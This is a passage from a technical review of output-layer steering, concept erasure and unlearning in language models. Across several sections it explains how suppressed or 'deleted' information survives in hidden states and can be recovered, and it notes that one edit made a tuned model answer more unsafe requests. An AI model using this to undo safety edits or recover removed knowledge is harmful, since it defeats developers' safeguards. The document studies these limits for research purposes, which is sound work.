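Making the edit depend on context helped more when the edit had to counter the prompt's sentiment. After negative prompts, LM-Steer produced positive continuations 41.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the fixed offsets.

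A singular value decomposition of the learned M gives further evidence that the edit acts on wording. Several of the leading directions match insults, though three of the first nine match only non-English tokens. Han and colleagues limit the method to conditions that depend on wording and don't expect it to handle sentence structure or persuasion through logical argument.

### EigenShift

Shaik and colleagues edit the singular directions of W itself. Their method, EigenShift, has five steps:

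1. Generate continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts, and use a classifier to find toxic tokens.
2. Save the final hidden state that produced each toxic token, and collect hidden states from non-toxic text for comparison.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of W. For each singular direction vᵢ, calculate the difference between its average dot products with the two groups of hidden states:

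   Δᵢ = average of vᵢ·h before toxic tokens − average of vᵢ·h in non-toxic text

4. Select the k directions with the largest Δᵢ.
5. Multiply their singular values by a factor below 1 and rebuild W.

The procedure requires no training. The main experiments covered five models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and an appendix covers four larger ones. The percentage changes below are recalculated from the raw figures.

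| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Change | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80% | 8.01% | −9% | 22.14 | 21.97 | −1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 11.13% | 4.71% | −58% | 6.23 | 9.84 | +58% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89% | 4.65% | −53% | 6.26 | 9.89 | +58% |
| MPT-7B | 11.13% | 2.33% | −79% | 6.80 | 6.90 | +1% |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74% | 3.24% | −67% | 8.99 | 9.33 | +4% |
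| LLaMA-13B | 9.99% | 3.89% | −61% | 5.69 | 7.83 | +38% |
| Falcon-30B | 11.10% | 4.39% | −60% | 7.29 | 8.37 | +15% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 10.85% | 4.38% | −60% | 4.93 | 4.99 | +1% |
| LLaMA-70B | 11.20% | 5.50% | −51% | 4.49 | 4.70 | +5% |

For Falcon-7B, the paper reports a reduction of 78.86%, but its own figures give 66.7%. It also lists identical starting toxicity for LLaMA-2-7B and MPT-7B, which may be a copying error.

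LLaMA-2's perplexity rose from 6.23 to 9.84, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 37%. Shaik and colleagues describe this change as minimal, which is hard to accept. Perplexity rose only slightly in MPT-7B, Falcon-7B and Mixtral, and GPT-2 XL hardly changed in either perplexity or behavior. They do not explain these differences.

EigenShift still compares well with methods that damp individual neurons. The best of those, AURA, reduced LLaMA-2's toxicity to 3.59% but raised its perplexity to 19.3. On MPT-7B, EigenShift had lower toxicity and perplexity than AURA.

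Accuracy on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, changed by at most 3 percentage points in any of the five main models. But these questions depend on only a few answer options, so they can miss distortions in the rest of the vocabulary. Perplexity can also miss distortions in informal language, because Shaik and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia, where such language is rare.

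### How much of the spectrum EigenShift removed

The results for LLaMA-2 at different settings show that the reported edit was not a mild one.

| Share of each selected singular value kept | Toxicity, 5 directions | Toxicity, 1,024 directions | Perplexity, 1,024 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.28% | 8.97% | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | 9.35% | 7.27% | 6.76 |
| 0.1 | 9.33% | 5.65% | 8.73 |
| 0 | 9.42% | 4.71% | 9.84 |
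| −0.5 | 9.20% | 1.41% | 64.91 |
| −1 | 9.36% | 0.48% | 448,801 |

The result in the main table comes from deleting 1,024 of the 4,096 singular directions. Scaling those directions by half instead reduced toxicity to 7.27% and raised perplexity by 8.5%, a much better tradeoff when the text needs to be fluent.

When only five directions were edited, toxicity stayed near 9.3% at every setting, whether the edit lowered their singular values by a tenth, deleted them or reversed them. If the edit had caused the drop from the unedited model's 11.13%, a stronger edit should have lowered toxicity further. More likely, the unedited model was measured under slightly different conditions or on a different random sample of text. Starting from 9.3%, the main edit would have cut toxicity by about half rather than by 58%.

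A model can score low on toxicity because it is damaged. In the last row, perplexity is 448,801, so the model no longer produces language, and its output is almost never toxic. Some of the reduction at milder settings could have the same cause. Deleting 1,024 random directions would test this, but the published comparisons include only methods that edit neurons. Without that control, the LLaMA-2 results are weak evidence that the selected directions are specifically connected to toxicity. The results for MPT-7B and Mixtral are more convincing because perplexity barely changed.

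### Why damping can miss its target

Damping shrinks a direction's contribution whether it is positive or negative. Suppose "cup" is the unwanted word in the toy model, and we damp the weak direction, which separates "cup" from "glass". The table gives the probability of "cup" in a context that favors "cup" and in one that favors "glass".

| Edit | Cup's probability, h = (1, 0.2) | Cup's probability, h = (1, −0.2) |
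|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Weak direction halved | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Weak direction removed | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Weak direction reversed | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Fixed vector (0, −0.4) added | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Halving the direction makes cup less likely in the context that favored it and more likely in the other, but greedy decoding picks the same word as before in both. Cup stays ahead of glass in the first context as long as the edit keeps any positive share of the direction, so only removing or reversing the direction can affect the greedy choice. Adding a fixed vector makes cup less likely in both contexts.

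With many directions and tokens, damping can change the greedy choice, because weakening some contributions lets the others determine which token scores highest. But it suppresses a word best when the unwanted contexts have large coordinates along the damped direction and ordinary contexts have coordinates near zero. The difference Δᵢ doesn't show whether this is the case. If the average coordinate is 3 before toxic tokens and 0 in ordinary text, Δᵢ is 3 and damping mainly changes predictions in toxic contexts. If the averages are 0 and −3, Δᵢ is also 3, but damping mainly changes predictions in ordinary text.

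Another problem is that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Replacing vᵢ with −vᵢ reverses the sign of Δᵢ, although damping either vector has the same effect. The published formula selects the largest Δᵢ, so it can miss a direction that strongly distinguishes toxic text if the program returned that direction with the opposite sign. Ranking the directions by the absolute value of Δᵢ would avoid this.

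In one published example, the edit changed the wording of the model's output but left most of the content in place. When the unedited model continued a prompt about a crime, it used an explicit word for the offense. The edited model described the same event but called it an assault.

### HeadEdit takes its directions from behavior

HeadEdit chooses directions from examples of good and bad behavior, regardless of their singular values in W. He et al. applied it to unnecessary refusals and tool calls, and to factual sycophancy, their term for giving up a correct fact under pressure from the user.

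Each training prompt had a bad completion, which the model had produced, and a good one. For tool use, the good completion was the correct answer the same model gave without access to tools. For sycophancy, another model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the good completions.

They then ran the model on the prompt followed by each completion, and summarized each completion's final hidden states as a single vector. For each pair, they subtracted the good completion's vector from the bad one's to get a difference δᵢ. They subtracted the average difference from every δᵢ, computed the singular value decomposition of the matrix of centered differences, and kept its top one, two, four or eight directions as V.

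Subtracting the average removes features that all the pairs share, such as a difference in format or tone, but it can also remove something useful. For tool use in Llama-3.2-3B, the eight directions captured only 43% of the average difference's squared length. With the average direction added back, the model kept 97.5% of necessary tool calls, up from 94.0% at the same strength, so He and colleagues included it for this setting only.

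They applied the edit only to the hidden state that produces the first token of the answer. Neither completion has begun by then, so the edit can work only if directions learned after the completions diverge are also informative beforehand. For tool use in Qwen3-4B, a probe using only the eight coordinates in Vᵀh ranked a randomly chosen task that needed a tool above a randomly chosen task that didn't 81.0% of the time, compared with 93.9% for a probe using the full hidden state and 71.1% for one using eight random directions.

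The number of directions and the strength, α, were chosen using a development set. For tool use, the search included values of α up to 16. At 16, HeadEdit would multiply the selected part of the hidden state by −15, so it can make a large change to a small part of the state.

### Results in nine settings

HeadEdit improved overall accuracy for all three problems in all three models. Each cell below gives the percentage before and after the edit.

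| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool called when unneeded | 97.8 → 52.9 | 32.2 → 18.8 | 100.0 → 68.3 |
| Correct decisions about tools | 57.0 → 66.1 | 52.0 → 54.9 | 63.2 → 67.0 |
| Harmless requests answered | 57.3 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 69.5 | 90.8 → 93.1 |
| Correct decisions about refusing | 60.6 → 71.6 | 65.7 → 70.3 | 85.1 → 86.9 |
| Answers that resist the user's false belief | 37.8 → 47.1 | 25.9 → 31.5 | 48.2 → 51.8 |
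| Factually correct answers under pressure | 37.8 → 47.1 | 25.3 → 30.9 | 42.7 → 49.4 |

Editing output directions was more accurate than all four methods that steer earlier layers in seven of the nine settings, and ranked second in the other two. Qwen3-14B also improved on every measure. The gains in factual accuracy are less certain than the others because the sycophancy test used only 200 questions, so a few points correspond to a small number of answers.

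A comparison with random directions supports HeadEdit. In Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues replaced V with random subspaces and adjusted the edit strength until the logits changed by the same amount on average. Only the subspace learned from paired completions consistently improved behavior on all three problems. A probe predicted the behavior better as the number of random directions grew, but editing those directions had almost no effect on the behavior. So a direction can carry information about a behavior without being useful for controlling it.

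The method also needs few examples. For refusals in Qwen3-4B, 50 pairs were enough to improve on the original model, and the improvement became more stable at about 400 to 550 pairs.

### What HeadEdit costs

The clearest drawback is that the edited models skip more of the tool calls they need. The share of necessary calls they made fell from 99.7% to 80.9% in Qwen3-4B, from 98.3% to 86.6% in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 42.2% to 38.7% in Gemma-3-4B. Overall accuracy still rose because the edit prevented more unneeded calls than necessary ones. The same edit could make a system worse in a deployment where a missing call does more harm than an unneeded one.

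The edit did not change the share of unsafe requests that each model refused. That share can stay the same while individual responses change, if new refusals offset lost ones. In one published example, Llama-3.2-3B answered a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages before the edit but refused it afterward.

The edits mostly had small effects on unrelated skills. The edit for sycophancy lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 5.2% and raised its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, by 3.8%. Llama's average accuracy on the science questions fell by 0.6 to 3.2 points, depending on the edit.

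### Comparison with preference tuning

Developers more often correct such behavior by training on pairs of good and bad answers. He et al. did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. They trained low-rank additions to the attention and feed-forward weights. The resulting change in the logits lay mostly outside the subspace of changes available to HeadEdit, which contained only 6.9% of the DPO change's squared length in Qwen3-4B and 11.8% in Gemma-3-4B.

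The two methods nonetheless draw on related information. A linear predictor using the eight coordinates of the original model's hidden state explained 57.0% of the variance in DPO's logit changes on new prompts for Qwen3-4B and 43.4% for Gemma-3-4B. For the original model's ten most likely tokens, it explained 88.1% and 71.0%. The coordinates are therefore useful for predicting where preference tuning will act, but tuning also changes the logits in many ways that eight fixed patterns can't reproduce. As He and colleagues note, this predictability doesn't show that DPO uses those coordinates.

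In all three models, HeadEdit made more accurate tool decisions than DPO, but DPO produced more correct answers under pressure. Results for refusals were mixed. Applying HeadEdit to the tuned models with its settings unchanged improved accuracy in six of nine cases, but it can undo part of what tuning achieved. In the tuned Qwen3-4B, it raised the share of unsafe requests the model answered from 25.0% to 38.6%.

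### How far an edit at the last step reaches

W multiplies the final hidden state after every layer has run at that position. An output edit therefore can't change what the layers computed there, including the stored attention keys and values that later positions will read. It affects the rest of the answer only through the token that the program picks and feeds back into the model.

He et al. used greedy decoding and edited only the first position of each answer. The unedited model generated the rest, so HeadEdit could change an answer only by changing its first token.

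In some of the published answers, the edited model gave the correct answer but the rest of its response was flawed. When a user questioned Gemma-3-4B's correct answer, Afghanistan, the original model apologized and switched to Russia. The edited model began with "Afghanistan" and kept that answer, but then apologized and told the user they were right to question it. In another case, Qwen3-4B began mid-sentence, with "question is about who", before reaching the correct answer.

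In a separate test, He and colleagues added a fixed steering vector after Qwen3-4B's last layer at the final position of the prompt. This changed the logits for every prompt tested, but it never changed the first token or the rest of the answer.

Changing how an answer begins can nevertheless improve accuracy considerably. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on math problems to train a single vector added after the last layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. The vector mainly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain.

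The effect was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preferred opening was "Step". Under greedy decoding, adding that word to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbed later positions. In both models, adding a vector one layer earlier gave a larger improvement, since the last layer could still process it. The first-word baseline from Sinii and colleagues would also be a useful test for HeadEdit. If forcing a suitable first word works as well as HeadEdit, the learned subspace is unnecessary, but a forced word can't depend on whether a request is harmless or dangerous.

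EigenShift and LM-Steer act at every position, so small effects accumulate. If each token in a 20-token text independently had a 0.5% chance of being toxic, about 9.5% of such texts would contain at least one toxic token. Halving the chance for each token would lower this to about 4.9%. Side effects also accumulate, so a modest rise in loss per token can matter over a long answer.

### Tied matrices extend the edit to the input

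If the input and output matrices are tied, overwriting W also changes each input token's embedding along the edited directions. The edit can then affect every layer and every position, including those in the prompt, rather than only the last step.

In the toy model, which is an extreme case, removing the weak direction from W turns the rows for cup and glass into the same vector, (2, 0). If the model also used these rows as input vectors, it would receive the same input whether a user wrote "cup" or "glass".

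Changing the final hidden state avoids this problem, as does giving the output layer its own copy of the matrix. HeadEdit never overwrites W, so it was safe to use on Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which all have tied matrices. Applying EigenShift to a tied model such as GPT-2 XL requires separating the two matrices first, so that the edit changes only the output layer.

### Which behaviors suit output edits

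Output edits suit behaviors that depend on a choice between tokens that are already plausible next outputs. Deciding whether to call a tool is one example, because a call begins with a recognizable marker and the model then completes it. Refusals often have typical openings, and toxicity depends partly on individual word choices. HeadEdit's results fit this pattern, since it beat preference tuning on tool decisions but not on sticking to facts under pressure, where the content of the answer matters as much as its opening.

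Editing output directions works poorly for strict requirements that a whole answer must satisfy. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues tested LM-Steer on Qwen3-8B with pairs of requirements, such as writing in Spanish and using 10 to 50 words. LM-Steer met both requirements in 13–18% of answers, compared with 72–91% when the prompt stated them, and much of its output was broken. Radevski and colleagues note that LM-Steer was designed for soft preferences such as sentiment. A method that steers earlier layers met both requirements in at most 1.6% of answers, so acting at the output is not the only reason LM-Steer failed.

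The differences between good and bad examples also need to point in similar directions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering vectors added to a model's hidden states had a positive effect on average but often pushed individual answers the wrong way. Steering worked better when the differences between examples were more closely aligned. Measuring this alignment before building an edit would be a quick way to identify unsuitable behaviors, although the paper did not study edits at the output specifically.

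Even for suitable behaviors, the published tests are narrow. Neither the HeadEdit nor the EigenShift study tested whether the effect holds when requests are paraphrased, conversations are long or the language changes. Shaik and colleagues used Chinese text to study how models detect toxicity, but not to test the edited matrix. In their behavioral tests, He and colleagues capped answers at 96 to 150 tokens. They always decoded greedily, so it is unknown how often their edited models would return to the old behavior under sampling.

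Changing the language would be an especially demanding test, because an edit learned from English refusals may lower the logits of English apologies but not those of their French or Korean equivalents, which have different rows in W. Long conversations would also be difficult, because the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt. If an unedited reply has already agreed with the user's false claim, the correct answer may no longer be among the plausible openings of the next reply, and a small edit would be less likely to produce it.

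## Why an output edit leaves the information in the hidden state

Editing the unembedding matrix W does not change a model's hidden states, unless the model also uses W as its input embedding matrix. A probe that could decode something from those states before the edit can therefore still decode it afterward.

### Two states with the same output

Deleting the toy model's weak direction sets the second column of W to zero. The state (1, 0.2), which favored cup, and the state (1, −0.2), which favored glass, now both give the logits 2, 2, −2 and −2, so even someone who sees every logit can't tell which state produced them.

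Someone who can read the hidden state can tell the two states apart by the sign of the second number. If the two states are equally common, that sign carries one bit of information about which one occurred, while the output carries none. Putting the column (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) back into W restores the original probabilities exactly, without any training.

A program can make the same edit by changing the state to (1, 0) just before multiplying it by W. The edited vector lacks the 0.2, but the last layer's output still contains it, and anyone who controls the program can skip the edit.

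### The insensitivity theorem

Reisizadeh and colleagues extend this argument to directions that affect the output weakly. They call a direction v of length one ε-insensitive if

min_λ maxₜ |(Wv)ₜ − λ| ≤ ε

Here (Wv)ₜ is the change in token t's logit when the hidden state moves one unit along v. Subtracting the constant λ removes the part of the change that all tokens share, which the softmax cancels, and ε limits what remains for any single token. In the toy model, the smallest possible ε is 2 for the strong direction and 0.5 for the weak one. The weak direction's value falls to 0 after the deletion.

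For a singular direction of a centred W, the smallest possible ε lies between σ/√V and σ, where σ is the singular value and V is the vocabulary size. In trained models, even the smallest singular value is usually well above zero, so an ε of exactly zero normally requires an edit.

The theorem concerns a piece of sensitive information S, such as the answer to a question that a model should no longer answer. It splits the final hidden state into parts:

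h = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

The vector r₀ is the average hidden state. The number μ_S is the average position along v, relative to r₀, for a given value of S, and ζ is the random variation around that average. The vector ξ contains everything perpendicular to v. Reisizadeh and colleagues assume that ζ follows a normal distribution with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ are independent of both S and the context C. They then prove two bounds:

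I(S; h) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Z is the token the program samples. N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, a measure of its spread that equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. With natural logarithms, mutual information is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

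The first bound comes from treating the position along v as a noisy measurement, with signal μ_S and noise ζ. The second comes from limiting how much S can affect the output probabilities. Changing S moves the hidden state along v by the difference between two values of μ_S, which changes each logit by at most ε times that difference, apart from a shared constant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two resulting sets of probabilities is at most half the square of that limit, and averaging over pairs of values gives the variance.

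Suppose μ_S is normally distributed with variance 4, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01. The hidden state then contains at least 0.80 nats of information about S, while the sampled token contains at most 0.0004. Changing W can reduce ε to zero without affecting the 0.80 bound, which depends only on the earlier layers.

### What the theorem assumes

These assumptions can't all hold in a real language model. The context determines the hidden state, so once C is fixed, no randomness is left for ζ to represent. Fixing C also makes the second bound trivial, because the sampled token then depends only on chance and carries no further information about S, whatever W is. The first bound does not fix C, so the two bounds aren't directly comparable.

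Dropping C from the second bound solves this problem, because the variation between contexts then supplies the noise. The same proof works as long as ζ and ξ are independent of S, which is still a demanding condition. If S also affects ξ, information about S can reach the output along another direction. For example, if the states that favor cup had a first number of 1.1 instead of 1, the logits would still distinguish them from the others after the deletion.

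The first bound is also zero for any yes-or-no secret, because a variable with only two values has zero entropy power. This zero reflects a weakness of the bound and doesn't show that the secret was erased. For example, if the average states for the two values are four noise standard deviations apart, checking which side of the midpoint a state falls on identifies the secret correctly 97.7% of the time.

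The second bound covers a single token sampled at temperature 1. In the unedited toy model, it limits what that token reveals about the two states to 0.01 nats, and the true value is about 0.005. But greedy decoding picks "cup" from one state and "glass" from the other, which reveals the full bit, or 0.69 nats. A direction with a small ε can therefore still decide the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Sampling repeatedly from the same prompt would also reveal which word is more likely.

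The proof covers one decoding step, though Reisizadeh and colleagues state that it extends to whole sequences. Small leaks can add up over a long answer, so a bound for one token guarantees little for a paragraph unless ε is extremely small.

The theorem shows that a model's output can be uninformative no matter how much information the hidden state contains, but it doesn't show that this is true of any particular model. Most unlearning methods also train the earlier layers, so they might reduce the information in both the output and the hidden state. Only measurements like those Reisizadeh and colleagues made on unlearned models can show whether they do. An edit to W alone leaves the hidden states unchanged, so the theorem isn't needed in that case.

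### Restoring a suppressed feature

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in networks small enough to trace completely. Each network compresses 16 input numbers into a hidden state of four numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input feature is present 10% of the time, with a size between 0.2 and 1. The output for feature i is

x̂ᵢ = max(0, uᵢ·h + bᵢ)

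where uᵢ corresponds to a row of W and bᵢ is a bias. Since there are more features than dimensions, features have to share directions, which researchers call superposition. In the main test, two features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions.

Samanta and colleagues trained the networks to reconstruct their inputs, then added a penalty on B's output while keeping the encoder (the weights that produce the hidden state) fixed. They used AUROC to measure how well B could be detected. AUROC is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance.

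Across 100 networks, suppression left B's output with an average AUROC of 0.505. Resetting one number, B's bias, to its value before suppression raised the average to 0.815. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the repaired output detected 35.5% of inputs containing B.

The repair worked because suppression had made u_B·h + b_B negative for almost every input, and the max function turned these negative sums into zero. In all 100 networks, B's presence still raised the sum, and restoring the bias brought the higher sums back above zero. Restoring u_B as well recovered the original output exactly. In a group of 30 such networks, that original output had an AUROC of 0.853. The output was imperfect because the hidden state contains only the difference between A and B, so A alone at 0.3 produces the same hidden state as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3.

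In another attempted repair, replacing the max function with an absolute value made B's output large again, but its AUROC was only 0.159 because the output was larger when A was present alone than when B was present. A large output therefore isn't enough to show recovery, and the test also needs inputs without the suppressed feature.

Language models apply a softmax instead of this max function, and many have no output biases, so the one-number repair does not transfer directly. But greedy decoding has a similar threshold. If an edit lowers a token's logit by a large constant, greedy decoding never picks that token, even though its logit still varies with the context. In networks with GELU, a smoother output function, suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007 while its AUROC stayed at 0.851.

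### When the earlier weights can change

Suppression cannot change the hidden states of a fixed encoder, so Samanta and colleagues also let the encoder train during suppression, using 30 networks for each condition. The table gives the AUROC for several ways of detecting B.

| Encoder during suppression | B's output after restoring its bias | Linear probe | Decision trees | Decision trees, with noise added to the hidden state |
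|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Trained at the same rate as the readout | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |

With a trainable encoder, the bias repair failed and the linear probe did little better than chance. B's contribution to the hidden state shrank in length from 0.2 to 0.0023. A set of decision trees, which can detect nonlinear patterns, still found a trace of B, so the failure of a linear probe does not prove that the information was erased. Noise a tenth the size of the hidden state was enough to hide this trace.

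A further experiment identified one cause of the shrinkage. Starting from the suppressed networks, Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output at all. B's contribution still shrank to 0.0025. When they kept B out of the inputs during this training, it stayed at 0.2. B is independent of the other features, so in their outputs it acts as noise. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this interference adds

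(σ_B²/n) eᵀHe

to the loss, where σ_B² is B's variance, n is the number of features, e is B's contribution to the hidden state, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training shrinks the parts of e that affect the other outputs and leaves the rest alone.

By the same reasoning, a direction deleted from W causes no interference at the output, so this mechanism would not remove it from the final hidden state during later training. Real language models are more complicated because their features are correlated and later positions may use them. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics.

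Recovery was also weaker in networks that learned their own directions and in networks with an extra trainable layer before the output. In 30 networks of the first kind, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658. In the second kind, restoring the bias brought the AUROC to 0.538. Restoring the output weights as well brought it to 0.688, compared with 0.787 before suppression.

### The cost of removing a shared direction

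Removing B's direction from the hidden state avoids the weakness of an output edit, but it can damage A. If the directions of A and B are unit vectors with cosine ρ, projecting out B's direction leaves A's with length √(1 − ρ²). This length is zero when the two directions are opposite. In the toy model, the rows for cup and glass have a cosine of 0.88, so removing cup's direction leaves glass's row with 47% of its length.

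A slanted projection can remove v completely and leave u unchanged, as long as the two aren't parallel or opposite. But Samanta and colleagues prove that any matrix P that does this must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

‖P‖ ≥ 1/√(1 − ρ²)

The factor rises from 2.1 at a cosine of 0.88 to 7.1 at a cosine of 0.99. This is because when two directions are nearly the same, the matrix has to magnify the small difference between them, along with any noise in that difference.

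Accepting some error doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose A and B each start with length one and have a cosine of 0.99, and the matrix can't stretch any vector by more than a factor of 2. Then the error in A plus 0.99 times the remaining length of B must be at least 0.72.

In the 30 networks with opposite features, removing B's encoder direction raised the mean squared error for A from 0.0203 to 0.0457, which is worse than the error of about 0.041 from always outputting zero for A. Suppressing B at the output left A's error at 0.0203. The output edit did not change the hidden state that the two features share, so it preserved A and left B recoverable.

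### Linear concept erasure

LEACE is a standard method for removing a labeled concept from hidden states. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that, for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. A linear predictor's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average hidden state, so when those averages are equal, its average score is the same for every class.

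Among all linear maps plus a constant that achieve this, LEACE changes the states least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where μ is the average state, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, and c is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. The fraction measures how strongly a state expresses the concept, allowing for correlations between coordinates, and the formula then moves the state along c by that amount. In the toy example, LEACE would turn both (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) into (1, 0), so no reader of the edited vector could tell them apart.

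Projecting out c directly gives the same guarantee but usually changes the states more. According to *MidSteer* (2026), the two methods are the same when the states have zero mean and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. An edit based on other directions doesn't give this guarantee unless their span contains c. HeadEdit's directions, for example, can miss much of the average difference between good and bad examples, and a linear probe could still use the part they miss.

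Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's hidden states for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict each subject's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Readers that LEACE does not stop

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear readers. Suppose the second number of the toy state is 0.2 or −0.2, equally often, when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Both classes have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the second number identifies the concept every time.

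The model's own output step can be such a reader. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) point out in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that each logit is a linear function of the state, but choosing the largest of several logits is not. Their example has four clusters of states, one in each quadrant of a plane, with opposite quadrants sharing a label.

The toy model's four rows also point into the four quadrants, so greedy decoding picks a quadrant's token for any state near that quadrant's center. Suppose the concept is present in the cup and quark quadrants and absent in the other two. If the clusters are symmetric, the states with the concept and the states without it both average to zero, so LEACE would leave every state unchanged. The next token would still show whether the concept is present. Neither linear erasure nor suppression therefore guarantees the other.

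Ravfogel and colleagues trained softmax classifiers with 4 to 8 classes on BERT hidden states from which an earlier linear method had removed gender. The predicted class still revealed gender almost perfectly. They trained these classifiers specifically to reveal it, so an ordinary output layer may reveal much less.

The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on face images with four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538–0.554 on new images. Small neural networks scored much higher, at 0.863–0.903. These figures may differ for language models.

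Erasing a concept that correlates with a wanted one also weakens the wanted one. In chest X-rays studied by He et al., 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, versus 11% of those without one. Suppose a linear score for a collapsed lung is higher by d, on average, when the condition is present. Images with tubes would then average 0.77d higher than the others. Erasing the tube concept makes these averages equal, so it must lower the scores of images with tubes by 0.77d relative to the rest. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores, on average, only 0.23d above a healthy lung without one.

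After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while that of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. LEACE had mostly made the correlated information harder for linear classifiers to use rather than removing it.

Newer methods try to prevent nonlinear readers from recovering the concept. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that earlier kernel methods erase a concept linearly in a space of nonlinear features, so readers that are nonlinear in that space may still recover it. Their method trains a series of encoders to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence between the encoders' output vectors and the concept. Erasing more of the concept tends to lower accuracy on the intended task.

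*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives two conditions sufficient to erase a concept against every reader. The erased vector must be statistically independent of the concept, so that no reader can recover the concept from it. The original state must also be perfectly reconstructible from that vector and the concept's value, so that nothing else is lost. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the state, which is false for the chest tubes, and training only approximates the two conditions.

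### Erasing at the last layer only

Even perfectly erasing the information from the final hidden state would not change the earlier layers, because the erasure, like an output edit, happens after they have run. A probe one layer earlier would perform exactly as before, and the model could still use the information at later positions.

Erasing a concept at an earlier layer affects only the layers after it, and attention may bring the concept back from other positions. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer. They fit the erasers in order because each one changes the states that reach the next layer, and erasers fitted to the original model's states may not match the changed ones.

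Belrose and colleagues used this method to remove part-of-speech information from language models. The loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. For Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Part of speech is an unusually broad concept, and removing a narrower one might raise the loss much less, but they did not test this.

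## What remains after suppression in trained language models

An output edit leaves the hidden states unchanged, but retraining the earlier layers might remove information from them. Machine unlearning attempts this by adjusting a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, without training a new one from scratch. Most unlearning methods change many layers, so tests of them are only indirect evidence about edits confined to the unembedding matrix W. These tests show how often information survives even when a method could have changed the weights that produce it. Most of the tests used open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

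### How researchers test forgetting

An unlearning test needs a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Three benchmarks are common:

- TOFU has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to remove 1, 5 or 10% of the authors. A model fine-tuned only on the other authors shows what real ignorance looks like.
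- MUSE uses news articles and books. It tests whether a model can continue a text word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content.
- WMDP has multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing gives 25%.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set. NPO treats the forget-set answers as bad examples and lowers their probability relative to the original model, and SimNPO does the same without using the original model as a reference. The losses for these methods are computed from the model's output, but their gradients reach every layer. RMU instead pushes a chosen layer's hidden states for forget-set text toward a random vector.

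### Facts that survived model editing

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tried to recover facts that they had deleted with ROME, which changes a single fact by editing one feed-forward layer. They counted a deletion as incomplete if an attacker's short list of candidate answers included the fact. With 20 candidates, attacks that read the intermediate layers recovered 38% of the deleted facts, and attacks that used only the model's text recovered 29%. Twenty guesses is a lot for a question with few plausible answers, so some of these successes may depend little on what the model retained.

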